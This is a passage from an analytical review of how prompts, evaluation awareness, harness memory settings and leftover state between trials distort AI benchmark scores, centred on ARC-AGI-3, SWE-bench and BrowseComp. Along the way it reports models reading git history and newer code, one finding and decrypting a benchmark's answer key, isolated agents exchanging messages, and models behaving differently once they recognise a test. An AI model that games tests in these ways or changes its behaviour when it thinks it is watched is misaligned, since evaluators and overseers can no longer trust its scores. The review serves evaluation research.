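Hua and colleagues' check with human graders also shows more sensitivity to templates than their conclusion suggests. The graders marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict changed with at least one template on 27% of the questions, and on nearly half of the GPQA questions. Hua and colleagues take the 73% that never changed as evidence that templates hardly matter. The averages were steady because changes in one direction cancelled changes in the other. This is fine for someone who wants the average, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model can answer a particular question.

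When a model judges the responses, the judge's prompt can also change the result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on ten questions, using two equivalent prompts. One judge preferred the same response under both prompts on only eight questions, and the other on only seven. In a larger trial by Polo and colleagues, changing the judge's prompt altered the ranking of four models for 36% of the templates. Both results concern judges that choose the better of two responses. Checking a response against a known answer is easier, and ARC-Challenge scores barely changed when Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with another model.

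### Worked examples and roles

Habba and colleagues found that worked examples, which show a model what an answer should look like, made models less sensitive to layout. Scores still ranged over more than 20 points on every dataset they plotted.

Worked examples were less helpful in *Brittlebench*. Even on the original questions, five of the six open-weight models scored lower with examples than without, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 33.1%. Examples made rankings somewhat steadier, but some alterations then lowered scores more. Quotation marks reduced Qwen3 8B's score by 27 points with examples and 16 without. One possible reason is that the examples ended with a plain letter while the system prompt required a tag, which gave the model conflicting patterns to follow. Such a conflict would have mattered less in *DOVE*, where the software accepted whichever option was closest in meaning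 to the model's text.

Many prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as an expert in the subject, and the effect on the score differs between models. The persona in *Brittlebench* changed the scores of the three Qwen models by less than a point but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 15 points. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the persona raised Qwen3 32B's score by 2.5 points and lowered Llama 3.1 70B's by almost 15.

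GPT-5's score fell 4 points with the persona. It fell about the same amount when Romanou and colleagues added an emotional phrase instead, and slightly more when they paraphrased the question. The role itself may therefore have had no more effect than any other change to the wording. To measure the effect of "you are an expert biologist", a tester should compare it with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, just as testing a hint requires a false hint.

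### Recognising a test

The opening text can also lead a model to recognize that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Real users rarely send a numbered exam question with four options. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) mentions exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py as obvious signs of a test. In one early case, Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval task that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to see whether it was paying attention.

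Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three main ways. The first is to question the model directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about each. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They summarised the results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found values up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

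These numbers also depend on the prompt. Questions that worked well for one model worked poorly for others, and using a fixed set of questions understated awareness by up to 0.08. Which model wrote the replies in a transcript explained 11% of the variance in scores for real conversations, and every judging model rated conversations with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A model that appears to recognise tests may therefore be partly recognising another model's style.

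The second way is to count how often remarks about being tested appear in the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. They regard any such count as a lower bound, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The third way is to look at activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the prompt came from a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that this works even though nobody had trained the models to make the distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer for all six models it covers. A probe shows that the activations contain this information,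 but not that the model uses it.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. Anyone who claims that one model is "more aware" than another therefore needs to name the measure. Li and colleagues also distinguish a model's ability to recognise a test when asked from its tendency to consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested and act on the answer. Their benchmark measures only the ability.

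### Whether recognition changes the score

There is good evidence that recognizing an evaluation can change how a model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an experiment in which researchers recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, telling it in one prompt that it was being evaluated and in the other that it wasn't. The difference between the activations gives a direction in activation space, which the researchers then suppressed while the model worked, a technique called steering. They tried four such directions, and suppressing one of them made the model moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions in the system prompt.

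Such findings have practical consequences for tests of what a model tends to do, as distinct from tests of what it can do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

The same experiment included two capability tests from LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark of practical biology. One tests understanding of laboratory protocols and the other tests planning the cloning of DNA. Suppressing the evaluation directions had no significant effect on accuracy in either. Since the same method did change behaviour elsewhere, this is evidence that recognising the evaluation had little effect on these scores, though it comes from only two tests on one model. In a separate check on a blackmail scenario, steering reduced the model's unspoken awareness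 but left it fairly high, so the LAB-Bench comparison may not have included a condition in which the model was unaware.

Steering can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the idea being suppressed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty cut its MMLU score by 16 points in one setting. A lower score under steering may therefore simply reflect damage to the model. Anthropic guarded against this by keeping the steering weak and by also steering with meaningless directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

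Recognising a test could affect a model's capability score in several ways. A model that works out which benchmark it is taking may look for the answers, as in the BrowseComp case. It might also do worse on purpose if it recognises a test of a dangerous skill. Anthropic looked for this in 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no explicit instance, but it warns that such a check could miss subtle ones.

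A more ordinary possibility is that the opening text changes how often the model refuses. On three of Anthropic's tests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, later versions of the model scored lower because they refused more often, while a version without the training against harmful requests scored highly. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates cases where the model Qwen3-32B thinks it is taking a capability test from cases where it thinks it is taking a safety test, and links the former to compliance. If that link holds more widely, a sentence that makes a dangerous question look like an exam question could raise the score by reducing refusals, without changing the model's knowledge.

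A more direct experiment would hold w, m and e fixed and change one line of c to tell the model either that it is being evaluated or that it isn't. That line would need careful wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built for studying this trait and counted how often it produced a particular marker. A line saying that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero. A line saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because people can also test a deployed model.

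Other models may not believe such a line. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose system prompt described a real deployment still indicated that they were in an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the style of the rest of the text. The experiment would also need a third version with a neutral line of the same length. Adding a persona lowered GPT-5's score by 4 points, and without the neutral line a tester could mistake a shift of that size for an effect of evaluation awareness.

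## How much a model may remember during a test

By step 200 of a long trial, the opening prompt may be a small part of the context. Most of the context is the model's own earlier output and the results of its actions, or as much of them as the harness has kept. Two testers can therefore start with the same weights, the same opening text and an empty memory store, and still give the model very different amounts of information because their harnesses keep different amounts of this history.

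### What carries over from step to step

Within a trial, a model's memory consists mainly of the record of its past actions and their results. It also includes visible notes, the text the model writes in its replies next to the action it chooses. The harness may pass the model's hidden reasoning back at the next step or discard it. When the history reaches the limit of the context window, or a lower limit set by the tester, the harness can drop the oldest messages (rolling truncation) or replace the history with a shorter version (compaction).

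The best-documented dispute over these choices concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. Later levels build on rules from earlier ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the games, which it calls semi-private because it has to send them to the developers' servers. It has published another 25 as a demonstration and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition.

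The score for a level depends on how many actions the model takes. If the human baseline is h actions and the model takes a, the score is (h/a)², capped slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Squaring the ratio makes the benchmark very sensitive to forgetting. A model that would otherwise match the baseline, but spends half its actions rediscovering what a button does, gets 25%.

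### Learning a game while forgetting it

In a game called cd82, one button turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to use them in the right order to copy a target picture. Suppose a model plays it on the official harness as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes it. The harness discards hidden reasoning after every action, and drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds 175,000 characters. An invented run might go like this:

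1. At step 4 the model presses the first button and works out, in its hidden reasoning, that this turns the container. Its visible reply contains only the name of the button.
2. At step 5 that reasoning is gone. The model can still see the earlier pictures and the button it pressed, so it has the evidence without the conclusion and must work out the rule again.
3. At step 6 it presses the second button and sees paint. To plan "turn first, then dip" it needs both rules at once, so it has to reconstruct the first one yet again, and it will have to do so at every later step.
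4. One picture takes at least 4,096 characters, so the limit leaves room for 42 pictures at most. By step 50 the pictures from steps 4 to 6 have dropped out, and the model has lost the evidence as well.
5. It presses the buttons again to see what they do, and those presses count against its score.

A visible note saying that the first button turns the container would have survived step 5, but truncation would have removed it unless the model had copied it into a newer reply. Compaction could keep the rule after the pictures were gone, although a summary can leave out a detail that matters later.

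Memory can also preserve a mistake. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 beat the first level despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. It carried a version of that error into the second level and never recovered, so better memory wouldn't have helped.

That analysis drew on 160 replays by two models that both scored under 1%. ARC Prize concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly named a mirror effect but kept returning to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. OpenAI's account of the harness suggests another explanation, since a model that loses its reasoning after every move would also keep reopening questions it had already answered. The replays don't show which explanation is right. GPT-5.5 returned no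 reasoning traces in the default tests, so ARC Prize studied it in a separate mode that asked for more explicit descriptions.

### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two changes. It let the model keep its hidden reasoning from step to step, and it used compaction instead of truncation. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

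Because the score squares efficiency, a model can triple its score without tripling its efficiency. If Sol had completed the same levels with 41% fewer actions, its score would have roughly tripled. But Sol also got much further in at least one game. It solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings, while no frontier model had got past the first level on the official harness.

OpenAI changed the two settings one after the other but published scores only for neither and for both.

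| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Oldest messages dropped | History compacted |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning discarded | 13.3% | Not reported |
| Hidden reasoning retained | Not reported | 38.3% |

OpenAI noticed that Sol spent less time reasoning before each action and followed more coherent strategies when its reasoning was retained. Adding compaction then raised its score and reduced the number of tokens it used. Both settings therefore seem to have helped, but how much each contributed is unknown.

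The 25 points might not divide neatly between retained reasoning and compaction even if the two missing scores were known, because each may affect how much the other helps. Retained reasoning takes up space, so under truncation it would push old pictures out sooner and could lose some of its benefit. Compaction has more information to draw on when the history includes the reasoning behind each move.

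In a third, smaller change, OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens, whereas the official harness counted characters. OpenAI considers the two nearly equivalent because most of the text is grids, which its software splits into one token per character. A gain of 25 points on the same games is probably too large to be chance, but OpenAI gives no margin of error, and with only 25 games the factor of three is rough.

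### GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses

ARC Prize now runs the benchmark with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context features each developer designed for its own models, such as OpenAI's preserved reasoning and compaction. In September 2026, ARC Prize published semi-private scores for Astra on both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings.

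| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
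| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The two most quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses runs from about 36 points at "max" to about 80 at "low". More reasoning at each step evidently makes up for some of the lost memory, because a model that thinks longer can reconstruct more of what it knew. On the Provider Adapter harness, effort hardly changes the score. The scores there are too close to 100% to show any benefit from extra reasoning. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the 1.3 points by which "high" beats "max" may well be chance.

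In the Standard column, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none", twice its score at "low". ARC Prize offers no explanation. Without hidden reasoning, the model may have reasoned in its replies, which the Standard harness carries forward. At "low", it would have done a little hidden reasoning and then lost it. The "none" run was also the most expensive of the twelve, which is consistent with longer replies but also with more moves. ARC Prize could check this by measuring the replies, since the benchmark's developer software keeps each full response in a local recording, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*. Chance is a less likely explanation. The observed difference is nearly 18 points, while the standard error of the difference between two independent runs on 55 games would be about 8 points even if every game had scored either 0 or 100.

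The same row is a hint about the question OpenAI's experiment left open. If "none" really turns hidden reasoning off, the Provider Adapter harness has little reasoning to preserve, yet Astra still scored 61.5 points higher with it. Most of that gap would then have to come from compaction or another difference between the harnesses, such as how much history fits before the limit. However, Sol may have depended more on its retained reasoning than Astra did.

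The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every setting. On the 167 game and effort combinations that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

### Whether the Standard harness stayed the same

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the semi-private games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison, and points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fairer comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, provided that ARC Prize tested both models the same way.

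ARC Prize had changed the harness at least once before. The original prompt only hinted that a model's reply would carry over to the next turn. Claude and some other models thought aloud in their replies, but GPT and Gemini models returned a bare action such as "ACTION1", which left them with no notes. ARC Prize's thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (1 June 2026) announced a new prompt that stated the rule explicitly. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. GPT and Gemini scores from before June are therefore hard to compare with later ones.

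ARC Prize announced no such change between July and September. In July, OpenAI described the model as seeing past moves and brief notes but none of its earlier reasoning, which also fits ARC Prize's September description of the Standard harness. The prompt and the memory rules were probably the same for Sol and Astra, although a small change to the code could have gone unannounced.

Sol and Astra may have had different spending limits. In June ARC Prize said it would introduce a hard maximum cost per game, and its testing policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000. All twelve Astra runs cost more than that. If a cap cut Sol's games short and Astra had no cap, part of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% would reflect the budget. Budget is unlikely to explain most of an eightfold increase, but a like-for-like comparison should give both models the same limit.

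### Claude Opus 5 in outside harnesses

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the official harness. Other companies have since self-reported nearly perfect scores for the same model in their own agents.

NVIDIA reports that AVO, a coding agent it first used to speed up programs for its processors, scored 100% on the 25 public games. AVO saves earlier results and reasoning in a persistent memory, and a second component watches for unproductive loops and redirects the main agent. AVO completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, while VISTA, another harness using the same model, took 7,542.

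Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler arrangement, in which the software appends every board to a text file and the model searches that file with ordinary command-line tools before it writes down its next few moves. The published code starts a new agent for each batch of moves, so the model depends heavily on files for what happened earlier. This keeps the history in the environment instead of the context.

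Strands' agent could run code and wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games, so it had help with calculation as well as with memory. The comparison is therefore too imprecise for Strands to present the difference between 30.16% and 99.95% as intelligence that goes to waste without a harness. NVIDIA is more careful and says that its result doesn't measure AVO's own contribution or isolate the effect of memory.

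Both companies also used the public games, while the 30.16% comes from the semi-private ones. The two sets are not equally hard. ARC Prize called the public games intentionally easier in June, but calls them harder in its testing policy. The scores fit the June description, since Sol got 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 4.9% and 1.5%. Anyone can also study the public games in advance, and ARC Prize itself has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

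### Tasks where memory settings matter less

Results differ on coding tests. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 passed between 34 and 37 of 45 tasks in every tested configuration of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The experiment included a year-old version of the agent, which changed the cost but had little effect on the score. The configurations varied the agent's tools and software as a whole, so the results are only indirect evidence about memory.

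*CTXAgent* (2026) directly compared ways of managing the context. In one set of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 96.6% of the time under all four arrangements. One let the prompt grow to 654,000 tokens without compacting it, while another compacted it three times and kept it below 80,000. The cost varied from $17.04 to $4.84. Because this was a single set of tasks with scores close to the maximum, the comparison could easily have missed smaller effects.

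The effect of a memory rule depends on how much of the history the environment preserves, which helps explain the contrast with ARC-AGI-3. A coding agent that forgets what is in a file can reopen it. In ARC-AGI-3, the game shows only its current state, so once the harness drops an old picture, the model can recover that information only by taking more actions.

### One interface for every model, or the interface each was built for

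A shared minimal interface clearly helps ARC Prize compare models from different developers. ARC Prize's policy is that no test-taker, human or AI, should benefit from extra information or strategy. If each developer brings its own context software, a higher score may reflect better engineering rather than a better model.

ARC Prize had seen that specialised software could be misleading. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

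The Standard harness also gives a model everything it needs to win, as long as the model writes down what matters. Astra did this well, inventing a compact notation with short formulas that recorded where each control was and which changes to make in what order. ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Astra's score of 62.7% supports this to some extent, because it shows that the interface allows scores far above Sol's 7.8%.

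OpenAI trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the history, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. It argues that if a harness removes those messages, the model faces a situation it was not trained for, and the score is a poor measure of what customers will get. The two settings contain no information about ARC-AGI-3, and anyone who uses OpenAI's current programming interface can switch them on.

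A shared interface can also unintentionally favour some models. The June correction is good evidence for this, because the original prompt had left some models with notes and others with none. The comparison with people also supports it, since ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad but could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

The two sides are closer than their headline numbers suggest. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a reply from ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet. He rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings open to every customer. He concedes that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

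The Decoder also describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's interface already had. If it did, the test conditions for Sol and Claude were less alike than they appeared in the official comparison.

The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses use different meanings of "the same condition" for two models. The Standard harness gives both models identical input, with one prompt and one rule for what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness gives them equally suitable input, with each model receiving its history in the form its training prepared it for. In the notation S(w, c, m, e), the Standard harness holds e fixed while w changes, and the Provider Adapter harness lets e change along with w. The Standard harness thus measures capability under one fixed condition, while the Provider Adapter harness comes closer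 to measuring it under the best permitted condition or in actual use.

Models receive identical input only at the first step, because each then reads its own replies. There is no agreed way to measure whether setups suit different models equally well, and a developer will naturally describe the highest-scoring setup as suitable. The tester also can't inspect the hidden state that the developer's software passes along.

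### An experiment that would bear on it

A useful experiment would measure the two scores missing from the table for Sol, and do the same for models from several developers. Each model would play the same unpublished games several times under each of the four combinations of settings, with the same token limit. The games would have to be hard enough to keep scores well below 100%.

If retained reasoning and compaction raised every model's score by about the same amount, the choice of harness would change the scores but not the ranking, under either meaning of "the same condition". If models trained with retained reasoning gained far more than the rest, the Standard harness would partly measure how well a model's training happened to fit the interface, and ARC Prize would have a weaker claim to be comparing the models' ability to learn.

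Two further conditions would help explain any gap. In the first, the harness would still discard hidden reasoning, but the prompt would include an instruction to write every rule and plan in the reply and copy them into later replies. If that closed most of the gap, the low scores would have come from poor note-taking, which a line in the prompt can fix. In the second, one outside model would summarise every player's visible history under the same instructions, so all the players would have compaction without using any developer's own software.

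The main obstacle is money. ARC Prize's six Standard runs of Astra cost about $240,000 in total, with only one run at each setting, so anyone who tried this would probably have to start with cheaper models.

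## What earlier trials leave behind

A benchmark may have hundreds of tasks, and a tester may run each one several times. In each trial, the agent works on the machine, searches the web and perhaps saves notes. If anything from one trial carries over into a later one, the later trial starts from a different memory or environment, and its result no longer estimates the same S(w, c, m, e) as the first.

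### Independence and the error bar

Two trials from the same starting state are independent if knowing the result of one would not change the probability of success in the other.

Suppose an agent passes a task 30% of the time from a clean start, and a tester runs ten trials in a row on the same machine without cleaning up. The first success leaves a working solution on the disk, and every later trial finds it and passes. Trial k then fails only if all of the first k trials fail, so

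P(trial k passes) = 1 − 0.7ᵏ

The first trial passes 30% of the time, the third 66% and the tenth 97%. The average over the ten trials is 77%, more than twice the true rate of 30%.

The error bar is also too small. For a score of 77% from ten trials, the usual formula √(S(1 − S)/n) gives a standard error of about 13 points. The score's actual standard deviation is about 25 points, because the whole score depends on when the first success comes. The tester would report 77% ± 13 points for an agent whose true rate is 30%.

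Shared state can also make trials fail together. Anthropic gives the example of trials that run into the same limit on a machine's memory. If any two trials have a correlation of ρ, then

standard error = √(S(1 − S)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With S = 0.5, 100 trials and a correlation of only 0.05 between trials, the standard error is 12 points, compared with 5 if the trials were independent. Running more trials on the same machine hardly helps, because the standard error never falls below 11 points.

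Testers try to prevent all this by resetting the environment before each trial. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, has an unusually explicit procedure. When the building phase ends, the software saves a copy of the agent's files, halts its container, stops the simulated customer and deletes the building environment. It starts the scoring environment only after these steps. If it scores several cases at once, each gets its own copy of the scoring environment.

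Other benchmarks document less. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reviewed what agent benchmarks report about resets and found clear statements for several, but for one benchmark it found no report of a check that all the relevant state had returned to its starting point. In another, agents can start background processes, and the documentation doesn't explain what happens to those still running at the end. Trials that run at the same time can also affect each other. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages, although they were supposed to be isolated.

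### Files and version history

Programmers commonly keep their code in git, which stores every saved version of a project with a note on each change. Deleting a file removes it from the current version but not from the history. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history from previous trials. This could happen if a tester restored the source files but kept the history. The folder would look clean but still contain the earlier attempts. Anthropic doesn't explain how the history survived or how much it raised the scores.

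SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs in open-source software, had a related loophole. Programmers have already fixed these bugs in later versions of the code. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reports that users of the benchmark found agents searching the git history for information about those later versions.

In that case, earlier trials had left nothing behind. The later changes came with the task, so every reset would restore them. The trials would be independent but share the same bias. A tester therefore has to inspect the state a reset restores as well as confirm that the reset happened.

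NIST uses the term solution contamination for cases where an agent solves a task with information that the tester didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the realistic setting. NIST searched its own logs for examples. In some SWE-bench runs, Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes to the code, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. OpenAI's o3 had used the internet to read a newer version of the code in two of 498 tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents had found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file.

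Successful cases were fairly rare on most of NIST's benchmarks, although its search tool may have missed some. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common, which suggests that the number of successes depends largely on how many loopholes a benchmark has. The logs are from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be better at finding loopholes.

NIST argues that for measurement it doesn't matter whether the model understood that it was cheating. A score that relies on a loophole won't predict performance where the loophole is absent, and it disadvantages models that follow the intent of the instructions.

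The simplest remedy is to remove the history. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a software vulnerability is exploitable, does this and provides only a snapshot of the code. However, a programmer fixing a real bug would have the history up to that day and might learn from it, so a repair benchmark would be closer to real work if it cut the history off at the date of the bug. The tester would also need to check that no later version remains elsewhere in the container.

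### Searches that became web pages

Testers can't reset the web between trials the way they can delete a container. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online but easy to check. When Anthropic ran it on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, some agents came across earlier agents' searches.

*Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how agents working on BrowseComp questions left traces of their searches on some commercial websites. These sites automatically create a permanent page for each search, with the search terms in the page's address. Search engines can index these pages, so later agents with the same questions could find them. One agent correctly worked out that it was looking at the trails of other AI agents rather than real content.

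The pages can affect a later agent even if they don't contain an answer. A search phrase can show how an earlier agent divided up the question or which candidate it had in mind. This would help the later agent if the earlier one was heading toward the right answer, but could mislead it otherwise. The post suggests that agents may converge on the same lines of search as a result, but it has no data on this.

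Each new run of the benchmark can add to these trails, so a model tested next year may face a different web from one tested today, even with identical questions. The post suggests searching the relevant sites for a benchmark's questions before its release and repeating the check over time. It also suggests sending agents' searches through a temporary environment that leaves nothing on the public web.

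Besides trails, Claude Opus 4.6 found the benchmark's answer key in two of the 1,266 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. The model was working in a multi-agent setup, where one agent assigns research to others. Anthropic later checked these results with a better detection program, which flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. The model still got 8 of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

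If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have been about 85.9%. Rerunning the questions is fairer, because it tests whether the model can answer them without the leak. For its best single-agent result, Anthropic instead marked three newly flagged answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both corrections are smaller than the standard error, which is about one point for a benchmark of this size. But they only cover runs in which the program detected an unintended solution, so they wouldn't cover a run in which another agent's search phrase gave the model a useful idea.

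*BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents that people have checked. Agents can't add to the collection, and they all search the same one, but the benchmark no longer tests how well they cope with the live web. *Glasseek* (2026) lists access to earlier agents' solution traces as one of five ways that answers leak. It keeps web search and recommends blocking particular sites and restricting access to files, though these filters only work for leaks that someone has anticipated.

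### A memory store that already held the questions

Some systems carry information forward on purpose. Son, Han and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*. In this system, several agents work together on a long question. Each agent reads part of the evidence and passes a short result to the next. The system also saves its reasoning on each question, called a trace, in a permanent store. When a new question is similar enough to an old one, it adds the old trace to the prompt.

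Dividing the work reduced the peak amount of data that the server has to hold for the text a model is reading. The peak was 14.3 MiB per question, compared with about 35 MiB for two simpler systems. Son and colleagues also wanted to know whether the stored traces improved accuracy. Developers usually test this by turning the memory off and comparing the scores.

In one repeated run, the store already held traces for all 100 questions because the run used the same random seed as earlier ones and so drew the same questions. The system could therefore look up its own previous conclusions. Son and colleagues had six groups of runs with identical settings on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require several steps. In every group, each run scored higher than the one before, which would happen by chance about once in 1,700 times. A second dataset, whose questions overlapped less, didn't show this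 pattern.

Clearing the traces before each run lowered one dataset's score from 0.2949 to 0.2282, so more than a fifth of the original score had apparently come from earlier runs. There was no sign of this in the results table, and people have little reason to look for a fault when a score is too high.

Repeated runs also varied far less with the resets. The standard deviation between identical runs fell from 0.046 to 0.003 on MuSiQue and from 0.052 to 0.007 on the second dataset. Before the change, error bars calculated within a single run had understated the uncertainty by a factor of two, much as in the ten-trial example above. The older and newer runs may differ in other ways, so the resets may not account for all of the reduction.

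Son and colleagues found four faults in their own tests and used them to derive four conditions that a valid memory comparison has to meet.

| Condition | How their own tests broke it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The memory really ran | The system saved traces but never read them, so the "memory" version had no memory | Count how often the system uses the memory, and confirm in the run summary that the count isn't zero |
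| Runs were independent | A repeated run could retrieve its own earlier conclusions | Search the store for the test questions before the run; any close match is contamination |
| Only the memory setting differed | One version had a corrected program for reading answers and the other didn't, which made a gain of 0.010 look like 0.370 | Compare the requests sent by the two versions, which should differ in exactly one field, and vary which version runs first |
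| The effect is larger than the variation between repeats | Differences they had been ready to report were smaller than the ±0.09 to ±0.10 seen between identical runs | Repeat whole runs to measure the variation, since an error bar from within one run is too narrow |

The first three faults each created an apparent benefit from memory. The fourth made a benefit of that size look statistically reliable.

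After making these corrections, Son and colleagues compared the two versions on eight datasets, with 100 questions for each version. Turning the memory on raised the score by 0.015, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to +0.046. It also raised the peak amount of data on the server by 0.368 MiB, or about 2%. They claim only that the effect on accuracy is probably no larger than about 0.046, not that it is zero.

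Even this comparison doesn't fully meet the third condition, because the version with memory ran first on all eight datasets. The version without memory failed to return an answer to 23 questions, while the version with memory failed on 7, and each failure counted as zero. When Son and colleagues dropped the questions that either version had failed to answer, the gain from memory shrank from 0.015 to 0.003. The records can't show whether the extra failures came from the memory setting, the running order or the time of day.

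They also ran a ninth comparison but left it out of the average because its questions came from the same sources as three of the others. A server outage during that comparison caused 17 questions to fail without memory but only one to fail with memory. If they had included the comparison, the interval would have run from +0.001 to +0.065, and they could have reported a statistically significant benefit from memory that was really caused by the outage.

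### The reset dilemma

Son and colleagues think that a properly controlled test of this kind could hardly have found a benefit. Each question in these benchmarks comes with its own evidence or needs none, and nothing from one question is supposed to help with another. After the tester clears the store, it can only contain traces from unrelated questions in the same run.

The memory could help only when the system found an earlier trace. In six of the datasets, the system's search rule would have found one for just 24% of the questions, and some of those matches came from instructions that appeared in every question. For the questions where the system could find a trace, the effect was −0.012, with an interval from −0.073 to +0.046. There were only 138 such questions, too few to show whether recall helps when a trace is available.

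If the memory store isn't reset between runs, a repeated run can look up answers saved from earlier runs. After a reset, the store holds almost nothing useful, so a benchmark of unrelated questions can't measure how much memory helps. Son and colleagues conclude that a memory effect reported on such a benchmark is more likely to be an artefact than a real finding.

This is convincing for stores like theirs, which keep the reasoning on particular questions, but it may be too broad for memory in general. A system could also save general lessons, such as checking the units or reading all the options before answering, and these might help with questions on any subject. The evidence also comes from one team and one system, which used fairly small models.

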